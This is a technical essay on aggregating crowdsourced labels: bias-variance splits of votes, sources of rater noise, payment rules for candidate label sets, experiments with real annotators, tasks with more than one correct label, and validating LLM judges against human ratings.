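Adding annotators corrects some of a vote's mistakes but not others. Repeating the whole labelling process for an item many times, with a vote each time, would tell them apart. Mistakes that recurred would count as bias, and answers that changed would count as variance.

### Bias and variance of a vote

For numerical estimates, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance. A vote has no such average, because it is either right or wrong. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, proposed a way to split its error rate instead, and Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues used a split of this kind in their 2018 simulation. Let $f(c)$ be the share of rounds in which label $c$ wins. Then

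$$\text{squared bias} = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1-f(c^*))^2+\sum_{c\ne c^*} f(c)^2\right]$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1-\sum_{c} f(c)^2\right]$$

The sum of the $f(c)^2$ is the probability that two separate rounds have the same winner, so the variance is half the probability that their winners differ. The squared bias measures how far the winning shares are from the ideal, in which $c^*$ wins every time. Adding the variance and the squared bias cancels the squares and leaves $\frac{1}{2}(2-2f(c^*)) = 1-f(c^*)$, which is the error rate.

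Two items with the same error rate can have different splits. Suppose that the true label wins 60% of the rounds for both:

| How the wrong labels win the other 40% | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong label wins 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Four wrong labels win 10% each | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first item has more bias because the same mistake keeps recurring.

Kohavi and Wolpert warn that estimating the two terms from observed frequencies gives slightly wrong values. With $m$ rounds, the estimated variance is on average too low by $1/m of its true value, and the estimated squared bias is too high by the same amount. The 2018 simulation used 100 rounds per item, so each error was 1% of the variance. A project with four rounds of labelling would underestimate the variance by a quarter on average.

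"Bias" is a misleading word for the first term, because it can be positive even when the vote is usually right, as in both rows above. Nor is it necessarily permanent. Take the photograph with the difficulty distribution 0.5 for cheetah, 0.3 for leopard and 0.2 for jaguar, and suppose that new annotators give single labels in every round:

| Annotators | 1 | 3 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, whichever animal it is | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
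| Squared bias if it is a cheetah | 0.19 | 0.15 | under 0.01 |
| Squared bias if it is a leopard | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

The variance does not depend on which label is true, and a large crowd removes most of it. With a large crowd, the squared bias disappears if the animal is a cheetah, but grows towards 1 if it is a leopard, because the crowd then settles on the wrong answer.

### Counting bias only when the usual answer is wrong

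*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000) defines bias differently. An item has a bias of 1 if the most common outcome is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the share of rounds whose outcome differs from the most common one. Both items in the 60% example therefore have a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.40.

With two labels, the error rate equals the variance when the bias is 0, and 1 minus the variance when the bias is 1. Variance therefore reduces the error on biased items, because any answer other than the usual wrong one is correct. With three or more labels, variance helps less because some of those other answers are also wrong. For example, if the photograph shows a leopard, a single annotator gives an answer other than the usual "cheetah" half the time but says "leopard" only 30% of the time, so the error rate is 0.70.

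Domingos's definition, when applied to single answers, shows more directly which errors more annotators remove. An item has a bias of 0 if its true label is the most common answer, which is also List and Goodin's condition for a large vote to succeed. More annotators then remove the variance and the error with it. If the most common answer is wrong, the bias is 1, and removing the variance raises the error. Domingos's longer article, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connects the definition to an earlier result about bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. According to that result, bagging makes a learning method nearly optimal on items where its most frequent prediction is the best one.

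An earlier example had annotators with an accuracy of 0.85 on four fifths of the items and 0.1 on the rest, which were misleading. With two labels, the two definitions divide the error of a single answer as follows:

| | Bias term | Contribution of variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohavi and Wolpert's type of split | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Domingos's definition | 0.20 | 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 | 0.30 |

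The error that remains with a very large crowd is 0.20, which equals Domingos's average bias, not the squared bias of 0.18.

However, Domingos's terms are harder to use across a dataset. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which applies these measures to the mistakes of AI models, points out that one cannot average the bias and the variance separately and then add them. In the example, adding the average variance of 0.14 to the bias of 0.20 gives 0.34 instead of 0.30. The calculation has to subtract the variance on misleading items, so one must know which items those are. The older split avoids this problem because its two terms always add up. Domingos objects that the older split can assign some bias even to the best possible classifier.

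### Whether the same annotators label again

Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues found that, with eight annotators and 32 labels, most of the error was squared bias when annotators were obstinate (low $\beta_0$) and variance when their beliefs were spread almost evenly over the labels. They explain that annotators with lopsided beliefs tend to give similar answers each time the labelling is repeated, so their mistakes fall on a few labels.

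This explanation implies that the same simulated people label the item again in every round. The preprint's description is consistent with this, since the simulation fixes the annotators' beliefs before drawing labels from them. If each round used new annotators, hesitation could not affect the split for single labels, because a new annotator answers $c$ with probability $d(c)$ whatever the value of $\beta_0$.

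The difference is easiest to see with one annotator and the cheetah photograph. Someone with no hesitation gives the same answer in every round. Half of such people are always right and half are always wrong, so all of the error is bias. But if a different person answers each time, the answers vary, and most of the same error becomes variance. The table gives averages over all the annotators that the simulation might draw:

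| | $\beta_0$ near 0 | $\beta_0 = 1$ | $\beta_0 = 4$ | $\beta_0 = 16$ | New annotator each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.19 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.155 | 0.248 | 0.292 | 0.31 |

The total is 0.50 in every column. An unlucky choice of annotator counts as bias in the first four columns and as variance in the last. Adding annotators brings in new people, which can correct an unlucky choice. The 2018 result therefore means that asking the same obstinate annotators again would waste money, but adding new ones could still remove their mistakes.

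### The parts of a rating error

Numerical ratings make it possible to separate the choice of annotators from their inconsistency. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias and noise, meaning the average error and the variability of error, are equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy. The book *Noise*, which Kahneman wrote with Sibony and Sunstein, divides the variability into three parts. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, define them as follows:

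- Level noise is a lasting tendency of some people to give higher or lower scores than others.
- Pattern noise is a person's own reaction to particular items, such as being harsher than colleagues on quantitative research proposals.
- Occasion noise is the variation in one person's score for the same item from one day to another.

Shared error is separate from all three. It is how far the average of a very large group would still be from the correct score, for example because everyone misreads the instructions in the same way or believes the same misleading chatbot answer.

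Let $e$ be the shared error on an item, and let $V_{\text{level}}$, $V_{\text{pattern}}$ and $V_{\text{occasion}}$ be the variances of the other parts. If $l$ annotators each rate the item $n$ times, and their individual deviations are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

$$e^2+\frac{V_{\text{level}}+V_{\text{pattern}}}{l}+\frac{V_{\text{occasion}}}{l\,n}$$

More annotators reduce every term except the first. Repeated ratings by the same people reduce only the last. Suppose that the shared error on a five-point scale is half a point, so that $e^2 = 0.25$, and that the variances are 0.2 for level, 0.4 for pattern and 0.4 for occasion:

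| Ratings collected | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One annotator, once | 1.25 |
| One annotator, four times | 0.95 |
| Four annotators, once each | 0.50 |
| Eight annotators, once each | 0.375 |
| Four annotators, once each, with half the shared error | 0.31 |
| One annotator, any number of times | never below 0.85 |
| Any number of annotators | never below 0.25 |

Four ratings from different people help much more here than four from one person. After that, halving the error that annotators share helps more than doubling the number of annotators.

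Chew and colleagues list remedies for each source of error. Clearer guidelines and a pilot test of ambiguous items can reduce errors that come from the item itself, including those that annotators share. Screening for expertise and calibration rounds, in which annotators practise applying the same standard, reduce lasting differences between people. Breaks and shorter sessions make each person more consistent. Chew and colleagues also recommend randomising the order of the items and watching response times for signs of fatigue.

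### Measuring the parts

Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders, in which 6,014 reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. They measured disagreement as the distance between each reviewer's score and the application's average score. Stable reviewer tendencies accounted for an estimated 3.1% of the variation in this distance, differences between applications for 24.1% and the residual for 55.2%.

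Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that changing reviewers' behaviour would do little for reliability, and that clearer criteria and more structured reviews would probably help more, though only gradually. The 3.1% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it is a share of the variation in disagreement, not in the scores. If half of the reviewers always scored one point too high and the other half one point too low, level noise would be large. But all reviewers would be equally far from the average in the long run, so the analysis would find almost no difference between them.

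The residual also mixes pattern noise with occasion noise. To separate them, the same reviewer must score the same application twice without remembering the first score. The distinction matters for the budget because repeated ratings can reduce only occasion noise.

The study also reviews earlier estimates of how many reviewers are needed. They use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single reviewer it was 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and between 0.17 and 0.37 in an early study of the US National Science Foundation. If one reviewer has a correlation of $R$, the average of $l$ reviewers has a reliability of

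$$R_l = \frac{l\,R}{1+(l-1)R}$$

At $R = 0.26$, reliability is 0.51 with three reviewers and 0.76 with nine. Across the earlier studies, reaching the usual standard of 0.75 would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application.

High reliability does not rule out shared error. If every reviewer gave well-written applications the same undeserved bonus, the bonus would count as a real difference between applications and would raise the measured reliability. Disagreement among annotators can reveal level, pattern and occasion noise, but finding an error they all share requires some items whose correct scores are known from another source.

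Chew and colleagues jointly estimated how the item, the annotator and the occasion affect errors in categorical labels. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviations of the effects on error were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions ("trials" in the study). In the model, a typical annotator has an 18% chance of error on a typical item. This rises to 32% if the item is one standard deviation harder, but only to 23% if the annotator is one standard deviation worse.

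Errors in this dataset were therefore concentrated on particular items, which limits what replacing weak annotators could achieve. But the reference label was the one the same four people later judged valid most often, so a mistake they all shared would count as correct. The two "trials" are two ways of scoring one label, and the second takes into account whether the annotator still accepted their own explanation two months later. Nobody labelled the items twice, so the figure for trials does not measure inconsistency.

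Studies rarely have the same annotator label an item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. In one exception, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. The paper describes this as highly consistent, but one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so some occasion noise may remain. For choices between two answers, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that an annotator who repeats their choice only about half the time probably has no settled opinion on the items.

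Researchers can also detect stable personal reactions without repeating items, by testing whether someone's past ratings predict their ratings of other items. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) did this for about 20,000 people. For the attractiveness of faces, the average rating from other people correlated at 0.590 with a person's own ratings. Using 20 of that person's ratings raised the correlation to 0.622. The gain was about three times as large for artworks. Some pattern noise is therefore lasting taste, which asking the same person again would not remove.

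Level noise is easier to measure but can be difficult to correct. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in two-week batches. Differences between batches, which included any change in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding differences between reviewers raised this to 16.2%. Some reviewers were stricter than others on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but reviewers hardly differed on whether the video froze. Subtracting one leniency score per reviewer would therefore correct the scores on some questions and distort them on others. The study recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches.

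These lasting differences also affect how many annotators an evaluation needs, because a strict annotator lowers the scores of every item they rate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the best number of annotators per item for statistical tests. When the calculation accounted for each annotator's behaviour across items, the number rose from 40 to 100 for one measure on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. On a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20.

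## What people do when they may choose several labels

The simulations assume that annotators tick several labels when they are in doubt. Shah and colleagues tested whether people do so in three experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with more than 200 workers. The workers identified the language of a text, the animal in a photograph or the texture in an image. Each of them got one of four versions at random:

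- one label per question, with a bonus that grew by a fixed amount for each correct answer
- one label or a skip, with a bonus that shrank with each skip and disappeared after a wrong answer
- any number of labels, with a fixed bonus
- any number of labels, with a bonus that depended on the answers

Everyone also received 10 cents for taking part. Because the payment rules were unfamiliar, the workers first read detailed instructions and went through several examples.

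More than 40% of the responses named two or three labels. Most of the workers' comments on the task were neutral and some were positive. Nobody complained about the interface or the payment.

To find out whether payment mattered, Shah and colleagues compared the two versions that allowed several labels. For each response, they recorded the number of labels and whether the correct one was among them, then tested whether the averages differed between versions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if payment had no effect.

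| Task | Questions | Possible labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 25 | 8 | 0.0004 |
| Animals | 16 | 6 | 0.0062 |
| Textures | 16 | 6 | 0.000025 |

Payment thus appears to have changed behaviour in all three tasks, but the p-values overstate the evidence. The test treats each response as independent, although a worker who ticks many labels for one photograph will probably do the same for the next. If the correlation between a worker's responses were 0.2, 16 responses would count as only $16/(1+15\times0.2) = 4$ independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of votes. None of the three differences would then be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also combines set size and correctness, so a low p-value alone does not show whether the bonus made the sets larger, smaller or more accurate.

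Shah and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They did not combine the workers' answers by voting, and left that to future work.

### Paying for an honest set

A worker who gets a fixed bonus loses nothing by ticking one label at random. If a project instead pays for every set that contains the correct label, the safest choice is to tick every label. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for a payment rule under which workers earn the most, on average, by ticking exactly the labels they think possible. The bonus depends only on test questions with known answers, which the project mixes in with the others.

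They proved that no payment rule can guarantee this, even with a single test question. Let $f(1)$ be the payment for a correct single label, $f(2)$ the payment for a set of two that contains the correct label, and $m$ the payment for a wrong single label. A worker who is certain that the animal is a cheetah must earn more by ticking only "cheetah", so $f(1) > f(2)$. Now suppose the worker thinks there is a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ that it is a leopard. The honest answer is then both labels, so $f(2)$ must be greater than the expected payment for ticking only "cheetah", which is $(1-\varepsilon)f(1)+\varepsilon m$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this expression approaches $f(1)$, so $f(2)$ would have to be at least as large as $f(1)$, which contradicts the first requirement.

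Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a worker gives each label a probability of either zero or more than some threshold $\tau$. They cite psychological research on how coarsely people judge, including Miller's finding that an average person can distinguish only about seven levels. The threshold must be below $1/r$, because a worker who has no idea which label is correct gives each of the $r$ labels a probability of $1/r$.

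Under this assumption, the following rule works. If any test answer misses the correct label, the worker gets only the minimum payment $m$. Otherwise the worker gets

$$m + (M-m)(1-\tau)^{x}$$

where $M$ is the maximum payment and $x$ is the number of extra labels, beyond one for each test question. Every extra label therefore cuts the bonus by the same fraction.

Suppose the largest bonus is one dollar, $\tau$ is 0.1 and the only test question has six possible labels. A worker thinks the animal is a cheetah with probability 0.6, a leopard with probability 0.25 and a jaguar with probability 0.15.

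| Labels ticked | Chance of including the correct one | Bonus if included | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.60 | 100 cents | 60 cents |
| Cheetah, leopard | 0.85 | 90 cents | 76.5 cents |
| Cheetah, leopard, jaguar | 1 | 81 cents | 81 cents |
| These three and one more | 1 | 73 cents | 73 cents |
| All six | 1 | 59 cents | 59 cents |

The honest set of three pays the most. Ticking all six labels earns 59 cents, but with five test questions it would earn only 7 cents, because the worker would have ticked 25 extra labels. Shah and colleagues proved that every other rule that rewards honest sets pays more to someone who ticks everything.

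More test questions also make the rule harsher for honest workers, who lose the whole bonus if they miss once. A worker whose sets contain the correct label 90% of the time would get through five test questions without a miss only 59% of the time.

If people do hold smaller beliefs, workers should add labels in order of probability for as long as each new label makes up more than a fraction $\tau$ of the total belief in the set. Suppose the beliefs were 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Adding the third label would lower the expected bonus from 85.5 cents to 81 cents, so the worker should leave it out. Raising $\tau$ can also make it better to leave a label out. At $\tau = 0.16$, the worker in the table would do slightly better without "jaguar".

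The size of a candidate set can therefore depend on the payment as well as on the annotator's doubts. A project that chooses its voting weights from the sizes of past sets should recheck those weights if it changes how it pays. A worker who prefers a safe bonus to a riskier one that is larger on average will also tick more labels. Shah and colleagues show how to adjust the payments for this, but the project has to know how workers value money.

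They also propose a second rule, which encourages workers to tick every label they consider more likely than a fixed threshold. For a threshold of 0.2 and six labels, each test question starts with 1.2 points. Every tick subtracts 0.2 points, and including the correct label adds 1 point. Ticking a label with a probability of 0.25 therefore raises the expected score, while ticking one with a probability of 0.15 lowers it. Points add up across questions, so workers don't lose the whole bonus for one miss. However, a worker who ticks nothing still gets 60% of the largest possible bonus, regardless of the number of test questions.

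### Whether smaller sets were more reliable

Allouche and colleagues used the sets from these three experiments to test whether smaller sets are more reliable. For each set size, they divided the share of sets that contained the true label by the size. This gives the chance of finding the true label by picking one label at random from such a set. The chance fell as sets grew larger in all three tasks, and they took this as confirmation.

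Part of this decline comes from the measure itself. Sets of two can't score above 50%, even if every set contains the true label, so a decline is certain if single labels are right 70% of the time.

A decline also does not prove that smaller sets should carry more weight in a vote. Suppose there are six labels, single labels are right 70% of the time and sets of two contain the true label 85% of the time. The measure falls from 70% to 42.5%. But under the likelihood argument, a single label has a weight of 2.46 and a set of two has a weight of 2.43, so the approval rule would be almost ideal.

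Allouche and colleagues' comparison of the voting rules themselves is more informative. For each number of annotators, they drew 25 groups and combined each group's sets in several ways. Candidate voting was slightly more accurate than the approval rule in all three tasks, mainly when there were few annotators. Ties may be part of the reason. If one annotator ticks $\{a\}$ and another ticks $\{b,c\}$, the approval rule chooses among the three labels at random, while candidate voting chooses $a$.

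The rule that estimates an annotator's precision from the size of their set did clearly better than the approval rule on animals and languages, especially in larger groups, but no better on textures. Allouche and colleagues suggest that one set may be too little evidence to estimate an annotator's precision.

These rankings are based on few questions. With 16 photographs of animals, a single photograph can change a group's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and drawing more groups of workers does not make up for the small number of photographs. The small advantage of candidate voting over the approval rule might not hold for a different selection of images.

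### Ten sets for each of 50,000 images

Wang and colleagues collected candidate sets on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PLCIFAR10, covers 50,000 small images in ten categories. They divided the images into batches of ten and had ten workers label each batch. Workers had to label every image, but they could not choose more than six labels for one image or use the same label for more than six images in a batch.

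The average set had about 1.4 labels, but doubt was spread unevenly among the workers. The largest set for each image had 3.49 labels on average, which leaves an average of about 1.2 for the others. So for a typical image, one worker ticked several labels and most of the others ticked only one.

Wang and colleagues made two versions of the data, one that pools all the labels that anyone ticked for an image and one that keeps only the largest set:

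| Labels kept for each image | Average number | True label missing |
|---|---|---|
| All workers' labels | 4.87 | 0.13% |
| Largest single set | 3.49 | 17.56% |

The true label was often missing from the pooled sets of only a few workers, and less often as more workers' sets were added. When all the workers' sets were pooled, it was missing for about 65 of the 50,000 images. If the workers had ticked the same number of labels at random, it would have been missing for about one image in five.

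This figure is the rate at which the true label is missing from the pooled set, not the error rate of a vote. Adding workers can only lower it, because pooling never removes a label. But pooling also adds wrong labels, and the pooled sets still contained almost half of the ten categories. A vote would have to pick the correct one from among them.

The largest sets, with three or four of the ten labels ticked, left out the true label for more than one image in six. This is surprising, because an annotator who carefully rules out the impossible labels should seldom miss the true one when ticking that many. Some of these sets probably came from confused or careless workers.

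The likelihood argument gives a rough estimate of the weight such sets should get. A set with 3.49 of ten labels that contains the true one 82% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2. If single labels were right 90% of the time, each would get 4.4, twice as much. The approval rule would give both the same weight, and candidate voting would give the single label 3.5 times as much, so the best weighting would be somewhere between the two rules. This estimate applies to the vaguest set for each image and treats all of those sets as the same size.

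Wang and colleagues also found that workers added some wrong labels more often than others, whereas the expectation-maximisation method for candidate sets assumes that they add all wrong labels equally often.

The workers earned one cent for a batch of ten images, and the platform received another cent. At that rate the whole collection cost about 1,000 dollars. Such low pay encourages workers to work quickly, and ticking one label is usually quickest. The average of 1.4 labels may therefore understate how many labels workers considered possible.

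### How long a set takes

Candidate sets save money only if a set costs little more than a single label. In their 2018 preprint, Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are faster when they may tick several boxes. The evidence comes from *Let's Agree to Disagree*, a workshop poster by Banerjee, Ojha and Gurari (2017) about why people answer questions about pictures differently. Workers looked at 144 such questions, each with ten earlier answers, and chose the reasons for the disagreement from a list that included ambiguity, subjectivity and poor visual evidence. They finished faster with checkboxes, which allow several choices, than with radio buttons, which allow only one, and the two formats gave similar results.

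The poster gives no times, so the size of the saving is unknown. The task also differs from ordinary labelling because several reasons can apply at once. With radio buttons, people must then choose between correct answers, which may take longer than picking the only correct one.

A closer test used dog breeds. Chang, He and colleagues (2022), in *DualLabel*, recruited 24 experienced Mechanical Turk workers, none of them professionally trained in recognising breeds. Each worker labelled 60 images from a list of 12 breeds that are easy for a computer to classify and 60 from a list of 12 hard ones. For one list they had to give a single label. For the other they gave a first choice and could add a second, less confident one. The average times were:

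| | Easy breeds | Hard breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | 7 min 49 s | 12 min 25 s |
| Optional second label | 11 min 39 s | 9 min 36 s |

Chang and colleagues conclude that a second label saves time on hard images, where the difference was statistically significant. But the single-label and two-label times for hard breeds came from different workers. The 12 workers who gave single labels for the hard breeds could add a second label for the easy breeds, and they were slower on both lists, taking about 24 minutes in total compared with 17 for the other 12. These 12 may simply have been slower workers, which would produce the same pattern even if the second label saved no time on hard images.

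The instructions also differed. Unsure workers were told to consider carefully when they had to give a single label, but to use the second box when there was one.

The averages over both lists are more trustworthy because all 24 workers contributed to each average. Workers took an average of 10 minutes 6 seconds with single labels and 10 minutes 37 seconds with the optional second label, an increase of 5% that was not significant. They added a second label to about two thirds of the images, so the extra labels seem to have taken little time, although a study of 24 people can't rule out a larger difference.

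The second labels were also less useful than you might expect from their number. Single labels were right 75% of the time and first choices 71%, a difference that was not significant. Second choices were right only 12% of the time. The two choices together included the correct breed for 83% of images if that 12% is a share of all images, or 79% if it is a share of the second labels given, compared with 75% for single labels.

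First choices gave the correct breed about six times as often as second choices on the first reading, and about nine times as often on the second reading. Candidate voting would still give each label in a pair half a vote. A project that can ask annotators to mark their favourite label therefore has good reason to do so and to give that label more weight.

Workers added second labels about equally often for the breeds intended to be easy (66% of images) and those intended to be hard (67%). The "easy" list may not have been very easy for people, since it included three sizes of poodle, and single-label accuracy was only 7 percentage points higher on it than on the hard list.

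Sixteen of the 24 workers preferred being able to give a second label. One described it as insurance against being wrong and felt less anxious about the choices. Another said having two options led to second-guessing.

### Sets and single labels at equal cost

Chang and colleagues used their labels to train classifiers and did not compare votes. Beñaran-Muñoz's 2018 plan for a doctoral thesis included creating real datasets for testing candidate sets as one objective. The dog-breed experiment planned in the preprint would have served that purpose.

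In their 2022 journal article, Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues presented two ways of learning from candidate sets. One combines the sets and then trains a classifier, while the other does both together. Their abstract reports an advantage over single labels. The finished thesis, Beñarán Muñoz's *On the study of crowdsourced labelled data and annotators* (2023), reports that candidate sets yield more information from the same number of annotators. Its learning methods also generally did better than similar methods for single labels. Neither abstract mentions the dog-breed experiment or any other test with human annotators, so these results do not establish that sets chosen by people have the same advantage as simulated ones.

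Equal numbers of annotators also don't necessarily cost the same. The studies of repeated judgements suggested that a set is worth 1.2 to 1.5 single labels, so collecting sets is worthwhile only if a set costs less than 20% to 50% more than a single label. Chang and colleagues measured a 5% increase in time, which is well below that range. But the two estimates come from different tasks, and the estimate of a set's worth is only rough.

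No published experiment appears to have compared full voting with candidate voting among real annotators at equal cost. The data best suited to such a comparison come from the 2015 experiments by Shah and colleagues. They randomly assigned workers to give either single labels or sets of labels for the same questions, knew the correct answers, recorded the payments and made all the data public. One could draw groups of workers with equal total pay from each version and compare the accuracy of their votes. However, each task had only 16 to 25 questions, so only a large difference would be clear.

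## When more than one label is correct

The voting rules so far require one true label, $c^*$, so a set of two labels can only mean that the annotator is in doubt. But people may also tick two labels because both are correct, or because the instructions don't settle which one applies.

Suppose someone writes "What do you expect from those clowns?" under a news story about a town council, and an annotator marks the comment as both "toxic" and "not toxic". Another annotator reads a chatbot's explanation of how to bake bread and ticks both "helpful" and "not helpful". Either of them could have any of these reasons:

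| Reason for ticking both | The comment | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator is unsure | "Clowns" may be a local insult for an ethnic group. Someone from the town would know. | The oven temperature may be wrong. A baker would know. |
| Both labels are correct | The task is to say how a reasonable reader would react. Some would take offence and others would laugh. | The answer suits experienced bakers and is useless to beginners, and either could have asked. |
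| The instructions are unclear | They do not say whether mild mockery counts as toxic. | They do not say whether a correct but far too long answer counts as helpful. |

If the annotator is unsure, asking more people helps, especially people who know the town or bake bread. If both labels are correct, there is no single correct label for a vote to find. If the instructions are unclear, extra votes mostly measure how people interpret them, and rewriting the instructions would be more useful. The annotator gives the same set in all three cases, so anyone who wants to know the reason has to ask the annotator.

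In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a task can have several correct answers. An ambiguous task leaves out information needed to choose one interpretation, such as who asked for the recipe. A vague task does not say where to draw the line, such as how rude a comment must be to count as toxic. In both cases, more than one label is correct for an item, which their later work calls rating indeterminacy. Better instructions can remove some of this indeterminacy. For example, the instruction "Judge the answer as a beginner would" leaves only one correct label for the bread recipe. But instructions are unlikely to remove all of it for properties as subjective as helpfulness.

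### From acceptable labels to a forced choice

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how an annotator arrives at a single label when several are acceptable. Each annotator has a stable set, which contains the labels they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. Carelessness may change the set they report, by leaving out an acceptable label or adding an unacceptable one. If the task demands a single label, the annotator then picks one from the reported set. For a group of annotators and one item, the model is

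$$O = F(E\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of annotators with each possible stable set. $E$ contains the probabilities that carelessness turns one set into another, so $E\theta$ gives the share of each reported set. $F$ contains the probabilities that someone with a given reported set picks each label, and $O$ gives the resulting share of forced choices for each label.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the comment about the council. Thirty accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic" and 30 accept both. One in five of those who accept both overlooks the toxic reading and would report only "not toxic". The reported sets are then 30 for "toxic", 46 for "not toxic" and 24 for both. When the 24 have to choose, a quarter of them say "toxic" and the rest say "not toxic", so the final count is 36 to 64. In the notation of the model:

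$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36\\0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.25\\0&1&0.75\end{pmatrix}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.2\\0&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.30\\0.40\\0.30\end{pmatrix}\right]$$

Full voting labels the comment "not toxic" by a wide margin, although 60 of the 100 annotators consider "toxic" an acceptable label. If annotators could report sets of labels, 54 would include "toxic". The difference of six is due to carelessness, which reporting sets does not prevent.

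The model assumes that everyone with the same set behaves alike on a given item. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. For example, when both labels fit, some people may always choose "toxic" while others never do.

### The same votes from different sets

Forced choices can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that two groups of annotators judge a comment carefully, and that anyone who accepts both labels tosses a coin when forced to choose:

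| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 60% | 30% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 40% | 10% |
| Accept both | 0% | 60% |
| Say "toxic" when forced to choose | 60% | 60% |
| Accept "toxic", alone or with the other label | 60% | 90% |
| Accept "not toxic", alone or with the other label | 40% | 70% |

Adding annotators to either group only makes the 60% more precise. Yet the difference between the groups can determine whether a website removes the comment. A website that removes any comment that at least three quarters of people could call toxic would remove this one based on Group B's judgements, but not Group A's. A website that keeps any comment that at least half of people could call harmless would keep it based on Group B's judgements and remove it based on Group A's.

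Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which sets of labels annotators accept only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every set an annotator might hold has its own answer option. Two labels allow three sets and a five-point scale allows 31, but forced choices give only two or five shares from which to work out how common each set is. The problem remains even when we know how annotators choose between acceptable labels, as in the example, where everyone who accepts both labels tosses a coin.

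Candidate voting also gives both groups the same 60 to 40 result, as the coin tosses do on average, because it splits the vote of anyone who accepts both labels. Under the approval rule the totals differ, at 60 and 40 per 100 annotators for Group A and 90 and 70 for Group B. Splitting a vote makes sense when only one of the ticked labels can be true, but when both can be, a project should count how many people accept each label.

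### Choosing an AI judge

Many organisations now use a language model, called the judge, instead of people to rate the outputs of other AI systems. They first check the judge against human ratings, usually by requiring each annotator to choose one label, treating the most common choice as correct, and counting how often the judge gives the same label.

This can favour the wrong judge if annotators and judges choose differently between labels that both accept. An example from Guerdan and colleagues, put in terms of toxicity, compares two judges with a group of annotators:

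| | Annotators | Judge Z | Judge W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Only "not toxic" | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Choice when both fit | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Forced choices of "toxic" | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Sets that include "toxic" | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Sets that include "not toxic" | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Judge W has the same sets as the annotators, but Judge Z matches their forced choices better. The published calculation gives 60% instead of 100% for Judge Z's last entry, which makes Z look closer to the annotators than it is. Judge W is better with either percentage.

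The first version of the study compared five commercial models on toxicity and found that the usual method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen from sets. Guerdan and colleagues extended the comparison to 11 tasks and nine models in the final version, where the largest loss was 31%. An intermediate version gives more detail. It used eight models, and the largest loss was 30%. The tasks in that version covered the toxicity of online comments, logical relations between sentences, the quality and accuracy of summaries, and whether a chatbot's reply was understandable and used a given fact. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, are now outdated. Each model rated every item ten times with a single label and ten times with all the labels that could reasonably apply.

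Guerdan and colleagues judged performance in two practical uses, filtering and estimating how common a property is. For filtering, they measured how often a judge and the annotators would make the same decision to allow or suppress an output. On toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight, although Mistral Small was the best filter and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. On the fluency of summaries, one comparison of forced choices selected a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by an additional 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the sentence tasks, however, the usual comparison identified the best judge.

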